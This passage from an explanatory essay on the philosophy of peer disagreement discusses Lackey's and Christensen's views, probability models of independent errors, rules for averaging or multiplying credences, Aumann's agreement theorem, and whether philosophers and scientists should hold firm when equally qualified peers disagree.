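Lackey could reply that Terence has given Keith new first-order evidence, whereas her view concerns the force of disagreement itself. Besong answers that she intends her view to cover everyday disagreements, in which people often have different evidence. He also continues the bird story by having Eva explain that engineering students have been testing holograms around campus, including one of a bird visible only from certain angles. If Lackey has already decided that something is wrong with Eva, she has a reason to discount this explanation too, although it should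 make her less confident.

Lackey could amend her view so that personal information doesn't help when the other person says something that would undermine your belief if it were true. Besong tests this amendment with two friends who calculate their shares of a lunch bill as $12 and $15, then each get the same answer again on a calculator. Lackey thinks you may keep your answer in such a case. But your friend's report that he used the calculator correctly would undermine your answer if it were true, so the amended view would require you to suspend judgment.

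Christensen's lottery case raises the same problem for the strong reading without adding any new facts about the ticket. The narrator is extremely confident that his friend's ticket lost, and he knows more about his own state than about hers. He should still become much less confident when she announces that she has won.

This leaves a weaker view, which Besong associates with the philosopher Michael Bergmann. On this view, high justified confidence and personal information are sometimes enough to let you stand firm, but only when the most reasonable conclusion is that the other person is mistaken. Besong finds this view promising and grants that Lackey may have meant something like it. But he objects that its defenders haven't explained when that conclusion is the most reasonable, so the view is little help in cases where we have no clear intuition.

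### When both friends have checked

Christensen's later work partly fills this gap. In 2011, he considered a version of the restaurant case, based on examples from Lackey and others, in which the narrator works out the shares on paper, checks the result and then repeats the sum in several ways on a reliable calculator. The narrator gets $43 every time, but his friend then says $45. He has seen her writing down numbers and pressing buttons, and she assures him that she worked carefully, felt clear-headed and kept getting $45.

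Many people think the narrator should hardly change his mind, and Christensen largely agrees. The case looks like another violation of the independence principle, since the narrator's only reason to suspect his friend seems to be that she rejects an answer he has carefully worked out. Lackey concluded from such cases that Christensen should drop the principle.

He instead asks what could explain the disagreement. Two competent people who have both checked a simple sum in several ways will almost never disagree about it, so something very odd must have happened. One of them may be drunk, having a psychotic episode, going through the motions without paying attention, joking, lying or conducting an experiment. The narrator knows he isn't joking and can be fairly sure he was paying attention, but he can't be nearly as sure of either about his friend. The remaining explanations therefore mostly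 involve her.

In the ordinary case, the narrator has the same knowledge about himself, but it barely helps. People often make small slips in mental arithmetic without noticing, so he can know that he is sober and sincere without knowing whether he forgot to carry a digit. Suppose ordinary slips cause 98 out of 100 disagreements over quick sums and something bizarre causes the other 2, with each friend equally likely to be at fault. If the narrator can rule out nine tenths of the bizarre possibilities for himself, the chance that his friend is wrong rises only from 50% to about 50.5%. If careful checking means that 98 out of 100 disagreements have a bizarre cause instead, the same knowledge raises the chance to about 89%.

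This also explains what went wrong in the library case. Keith may know that he is sober and wide awake, but an identical twin would have fooled him anyway. Personal information helps only when it bears on the likely explanations of a disagreement. High confidence matters because it usually indicates a method that makes ordinary mistakes unlikely.

Christensen concedes an important point to Lackey here. In 2007 he wrote that the narrator has no reason to favor his own opinion to the extent that he has evidence that his friend used the same kind of reasoning. In the new case the narrator has plenty of such evidence, and only his personal information entitles him to doubt it. Christensen acknowledges that he draws heavily on Lackey's analysis, though he widens her notion of personal information to include knowing that you are sincere.

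He is right, however, that this does not require him to give up the independence principle. The narrator could have worked out the whole argument before he saw the bill, because it doesn't use his answer of $43. The argument also doesn't justify standing firm in politics or philosophy, where disagreement is common and doesn't need a bizarre explanation.

### Where the explanations disagree

In the story as Christensen tells it, all three explanations imply that the narrator may dismiss the friend who says $450. They differ if he knows that she is as sober, attentive and sincere as he is, and that she has carefully compared her answer with the bill. On both Lackey's and Christensen's views, he should then take her answer seriously. For Lackey, this is because the narrator has lost the personal information that broke the symmetry, and for Christensen, it is because the narrator has lost his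 independent reason for blaming her. Kelly could still let him reject her answer because he can see that it is more than the whole bill. Most people would probably side with Kelly, but it is doubtful that anyone can imagine knowing all this about someone who says $450.

They can also disagree about a friend who has checked carefully and is wrong. Suppose the correct share is $43 and she has got $45 every time because of a mental malfunction she had no sign of. She can use Christensen's argument too, since she knows that she is sincere and felt attentive, and can't be as sure of this about the narrator. Both friends may then reasonably stand firm. Lackey's view gives the same result if the friend's confidence was justified despite the malfunction. Kelly could let the narrator keep believing $43 without letting the friend keep believing $45, because only the narrator has reasoned correctly.

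## How should confidence change, and would careful reasoners end up agreeing?

Christensen says that the narrator should give $43 and $45 roughly equal credence, but he gives no numerical credences. A simple probability model can supply some, but only as an illustration, because its error rates are made up.

Suppose that each friend gets the share right with probability r. Their errors are independent, so one friend's slip does not make the other's more likely, and two wrong answers never coincide. If r is 0.99, then 10,000 dinners would on average turn out like this:

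| What happens | Dinners | Do they disagree? |
|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 9,801 | No |
| Only the narrator is right | 99 | Yes |
| Only his friend is right | 99 | Yes |
| Both are wrong | 1 | Yes |

When his friend says $45, the narrator learns that this is one of the 199 dinners at which they disagree. He is right at 99 of them, so his credence in $43 should fall from 99% to 49.7%. His credence in $45 should rise to 49.7% too, which leaves 0.5% for some third amount. For any reliability r, the friends disagree with probability 1 − r², and the narrator alone is right with probability r(1 − r). Dividing the second probability by the first gives his new credence in his own answer, r/(1 + r), which is never more than a half.

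If his friend is right only 95% of the time, he alone will be right at 495 dinners, she alone at 95, and neither at 5. His credence in $43 should then fall to 495/595, or about 83%. She makes five times as many mistakes as he does, but her answer still gives him a good reason to check his own.

Christensen adds that if a few more peers got $45, the narrator should disbelieve $43 rather than merely doubt it. Suppose two friends say $45. Even if everyone who made a mistake got the same wrong answer, $45 would be 99 times as likely as $43, because the three answers require only one mistake if $45 is correct but two if $43 is correct.

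These figures depend on the errors being independent. If a smudge makes a 7 on the bill look like a 1, everyone may get the same wrong answer. Justin adapts an example from Carey that allows for shared mistakes, in which two copy editors count the errors in the same texts. Both are right 80% of the time, and they agree on a wrong answer 10% of the time. In the other 10% they disagree, and each is right in half of those cases. Each editor is therefore right 85% of the time overall. When they agree, the chance that they are right rises only to 89%, whereas it would rise to at least 97% if their errors were independent. When they disagree, each editor's chance of being right still falls to 50%.

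### Why not take the average?

On what Weber calls the standard interpretation of the equal weight view, peers should adopt the average of their credences. This is almost right in the ordinary case, since the narrator's credence in $43 is 99% and his friend's is close to zero. But it fails when they both get $43, as it did for the doctors who agreed on a dosage. Averaging would leave both friends at 99%, although they are both wrong at only one dinner in 10,000. Even if their answers always matched when both were wrong, they would be right at 9,801 of the 9,802 dinners where they agreed, or 99.99%.

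Averaging also causes trouble when peers disagree. Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What is the "Equal Weight View"?*, looked for a precise rule that a Bayesian could accept. Bayesians represent opinions as probabilities and revise them by the rules of probability. To illustrate Jehle and Fitelson's numbers, suppose two peers waiting for a bus disagree about whether the regular driver is on duty and whether the bus will be late.

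| Possibility | First peer | Second peer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular driver, late | 10% | 55% | 32.5% |
| Regular driver, on time | 20% | 25% | 22.5% |
| Other driver, late | 30% | 15% | 22.5% |
| Other driver, on time | 40% | 5% | 22.5% |

Then they learn that the regular driver is on duty. If they have already averaged their credences, they should now be 59% confident that the bus will be late (32.5 divided by 55). If they take in the news before averaging, their credences become 33% and 69%, which average to 51%. The order should make no difference, since they have the same information either way. Averaging also reverses their original shared view that the regular driver makes a late bus slightly less likely. After averaging, they think he makes it more likely.

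Jehle and Fitelson found that peers can avoid these problems if they only have to come close to the average, though in this example they must be allowed to miss it by more than six percentage points. Even then, peers cannot always both agree exactly and move equally far from where they started. A defender of the equal weight view has to decide which matters more. Justin replies that such difficulties affect one way of making conciliationism precise, not the view itself.

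*Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) proposed a different family of rules. In the simplest one, peers multiply their credences in each possibility and then rescale the results to add up to 100%. The peers at the bus stop get 52% whichever order they follow. Christensen's two doctors, whose credences in the same dosage were 0.97 and 0.96, end up at about 0.999. Easwaran and colleagues call this synergy, because each opinion strengthens the other.

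But multiplying can change confidence too much. According to *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), when opinions concern objective chances, the rule in effect adds the other person's evidence to your own. That is useful if she has evidence you lack. But suppose two forecasters study the same data and both put the chance of rain at 60%. Multiplying would raise their confidence to 69%, although neither has told the other anything new about the weather.

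The friends who both get $43 also have the same evidence, yet they should become more confident. The bill settles what the share is, so they have only their arithmetic to doubt, and their agreement removes most of that doubt. The forecasters are unsure mainly because the data leave the weather open, and agreeing doesn't change that. A rule that uses only the two credences cannot distinguish these cases. Elga's version of the equal weight view can, because he tells people to estimate, as if they had not yet done the sum, their chance of being right if they disagree in these circumstances. The calculation about the 199 dinners gives that estimate for the narrator.

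### Agreeing to disagree

If both friends make that calculation, they will end up with the same credences. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people must have the same credence in a claim if they meet these conditions:

- They have a common prior, which means that their credences were the same before either of them learned anything.
- They have updated faultlessly, by applying Bayes' rule (the standard rule for revising probabilities) to what each has learned.
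- Their resulting credences, called posteriors, are common knowledge. Both know them, both know that both know them, and so on without end.

The proof starts with the set of possibilities consistent with the two people's common knowledge. We can divide this set into parts according to what the first person might have learned. If it is common knowledge that her credence in the claim is 70%, it must be 70% in every part, so the claim has a probability of 70% in the whole set. What the second person might have learned divides the set differently, but his credence must also equal the claim's probability in the whole set, so it is 70% too.

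Common knowledge is a demanding condition. Suppose someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, at random. Maya learns whether the number is in the lower or the upper pair, and Tom learns only whether it is 4. Both want to know how likely it is that the number is either 1 or 4. The card is a 1, so Maya's credence is one half and Tom's is one third. They can work out each other's credences, but these are not common knowledge. Tom can't rule out that the card is a 3. If it were, Maya would think it might be a 4, and therefore that Tom might be certain of the answer.

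They can reach agreement by announcing their credences in turn. When Tom says "one third", he publicly rules out the 4. If the card were a 3, Maya would now know it and her credence would drop to zero. She repeats "one half" instead, so Tom realizes that the card is a 1 or a 2 and raises his credence to one half. He moves all the way to her view because he learns something new from her answer.

Aumann's theorem does not settle the restaurant case, because Aumann assumed that nobody makes mistakes in reasoning, and at least one of the friends has made one. Both have learned the same facts from the bill, which determine the correct share. If they had updated faultlessly, both would have been certain of that share from the start.

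The theorem would apply if the friends ignored the bill and treated their two answers as their only evidence. If they also had the same prior beliefs about how often each makes mistakes, both would give each answer a credence of 49.7%. But the narrator would have to treat his own answer like a thermometer reading, and Kelly denies that someone who has recognized what the evidence supports must do this. The calculation therefore does not show that the narrator should set his reasoning aside.

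Agreement also depends on the common prior. Suppose each friend had started out believing "I am right 99% of the time, and my friend is right 95% of the time." Both could update perfectly on their disagreement and still be 83% confident in their own answers. The friends at the restaurant can't reasonably think this, because their record shows that they are equally good. People who disagree about politics or religion usually have no such record, so they may go on disagreeing because they trust different people.

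### Simplicity or fit?

People may also weigh the same evidence differently, as Christensen supposes when he first introduces the two doctors who disagree about a diagnosis. Diagnosis A is simpler, while B fits the symptoms slightly better. One doctor is more impressed by simplicity and is 65% confident in A, while his colleague is more impressed by fit and is 35% confident in A.

Uniqueness is the view that a body of evidence supports only one fully rational credence in a claim. Permissivists think the same evidence sometimes supports more than one, so they might say that both doctors are rational and can keep their opinions. To test this, Christensen supposes that the treatment for A is excruciatingly painful. A doctor who kept his opinion would have to admit that his colleague's 35% is as well supported as his own 65%, and then put the patient through that treatment because 65% happens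 to be the figure he reached.

Christensen asks whether the colleague's way of weighing evidence generally leads to beliefs as accurate as the doctor's own. If it does, the doctor has no reason to think he is closer to the truth this time. Otherwise, he should not grant that his colleague's way is equally rational. Christensen also points out that even a permissivist will think some credences are unreasonable, so a very large disagreement suggests that at least one doctor's credence is unreasonable.

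Christensen's later view, that disagreement casts doubt on people's reliability, makes the argument less dependent on uniqueness. But the argument works best when people have some idea of how accurate each other's judgments have been. Philosophers seldom find out which of them was right, so they have less to go on than doctors, who can often find out whether a patient recovered.

### How much should philosophers doubt?

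The philosopher Peter van Inwagen worried that if people had to give up their opinions whenever equally qualified people disagreed, philosophers would have to give up almost all of theirs. Christensen largely accepts this. He thinks peers rarely disagree about most of mathematics, science and everyday life, but often disagree where evidence is scarce or people are bad at judging it, as in philosophy. He thinks he should be less confident even in his own paper's conclusions if half of his peers read it carefully and were unconvinced, and he had no independent reason to think they were the ones missing something.

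Elga argued that conciliationism does not require people to lose confidence in all their controversial views. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and also about many related moral, religious and factual questions. If Ann sets all of these aside, she has no definite opinion about how reliable Beth is, so she need not treat Beth as a peer. Christensen answers that Ann may still know that Beth is honest, intelligent and familiar with the arguments. If Ann thinks these qualities are the main ones that help people answer hard questions, she has a good reason to take Beth's opinion seriously.

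It also matters how people came to their opinions. Christensen imagines that 117 people reject a claim that only four accept. If the 117 reached their conclusion independently, the four should probably change their minds. If 116 of them took the other one's word for it, the four have much less reason to. Philosophers who share teachers and read the same books are presumably somewhere between these two cases.

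### Does conciliationism undermine itself?

Many good philosophers reject conciliationism, so conciliationists should apparently become less confident in it. Elga thought this revealed a deeper problem, which Littlejohn (2014) explains in *A Note Concerning Conciliationism and Self-Defeat* using Elga's example of a consumer magazine. The magazine recommends buying only toaster X, but it also recommends following a rival magazine's advice, which is to buy only toaster Y, so readers cannot follow both recommendations.

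Littlejohn replies that conciliationism is different. It can consistently require someone to suspend judgment about conciliationism itself, because it does not also require her to believe it. She can still become less confident when a friend disagrees about a bill, just as a patient can follow a treatment plan without being sure that it is the best one. This reply defends the consistency of conciliationism but does not justify confidence that it is true. Christensen accepts that his colleagues' disagreement is a reason to doubt it, though he admitted to Marshall that he is probably more confident than he should be.

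### Should scientists hold firm?

Philosophers of science often defend people who stick to their theories when their peers disagree. In *The puzzle of scientific disagreement*, Cocchiaro and Trpin (2025) examine the conflict between this view and conciliationism through a dispute early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Neil Ferguson of Imperial College and Johan Giesecke, who advised Sweden's public health agency, disagreed about what proportion of infected people died and whether strict measures would greatly reduce deaths in the long run. They had roughly the same data, mainly from China and Italy, but neither changed his mind.

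Cocchiaro and Trpin argue that neither scientist could easily dismiss the other. Scientists can be peers if they have similar records of success, even if their methods differ. Ferguson said that most epidemiologists agreed with him, but in April 2020 much of the research had not been peer reviewed, and the colleagues he knew may have shared his assumptions. Even if the data permitted both opinions, each scientist had reason to worry that his own was inaccurate.

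But if scientists always move toward their peers' views, a field may settle on a false theory too soon. Cocchiaro and Trpin cite historical cases and computer models in which a scientific community benefits when some members resist strong evidence against their favorite theories. They think holding firm is more reasonable when scientists expect further evidence or when doing so keeps different lines of research going. They favor conciliation in simple factual disputes, but conclude that Ferguson and Giesecke may well have been rational to hold firm.

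Expecting further evidence does not by itself justify confidence. The friends at the restaurant could settle their dispute with a calculator in a minute, but the narrator should not remain 99% confident in the meantime. Science also benefits mainly from what researchers investigate, and a researcher can spend years testing a hypothesis she thinks is only 40% likely. Christensen grants that people may work harder on theories they are sure of, but says this would make their overconfidence useful, not rational. Overconfidence can also do harm when governments rely on scientists' advice. As advisers, Ferguson and Giesecke were in much the same position as the doctor choosing a painful treatment, who should take his colleague's opinion into account before acting.
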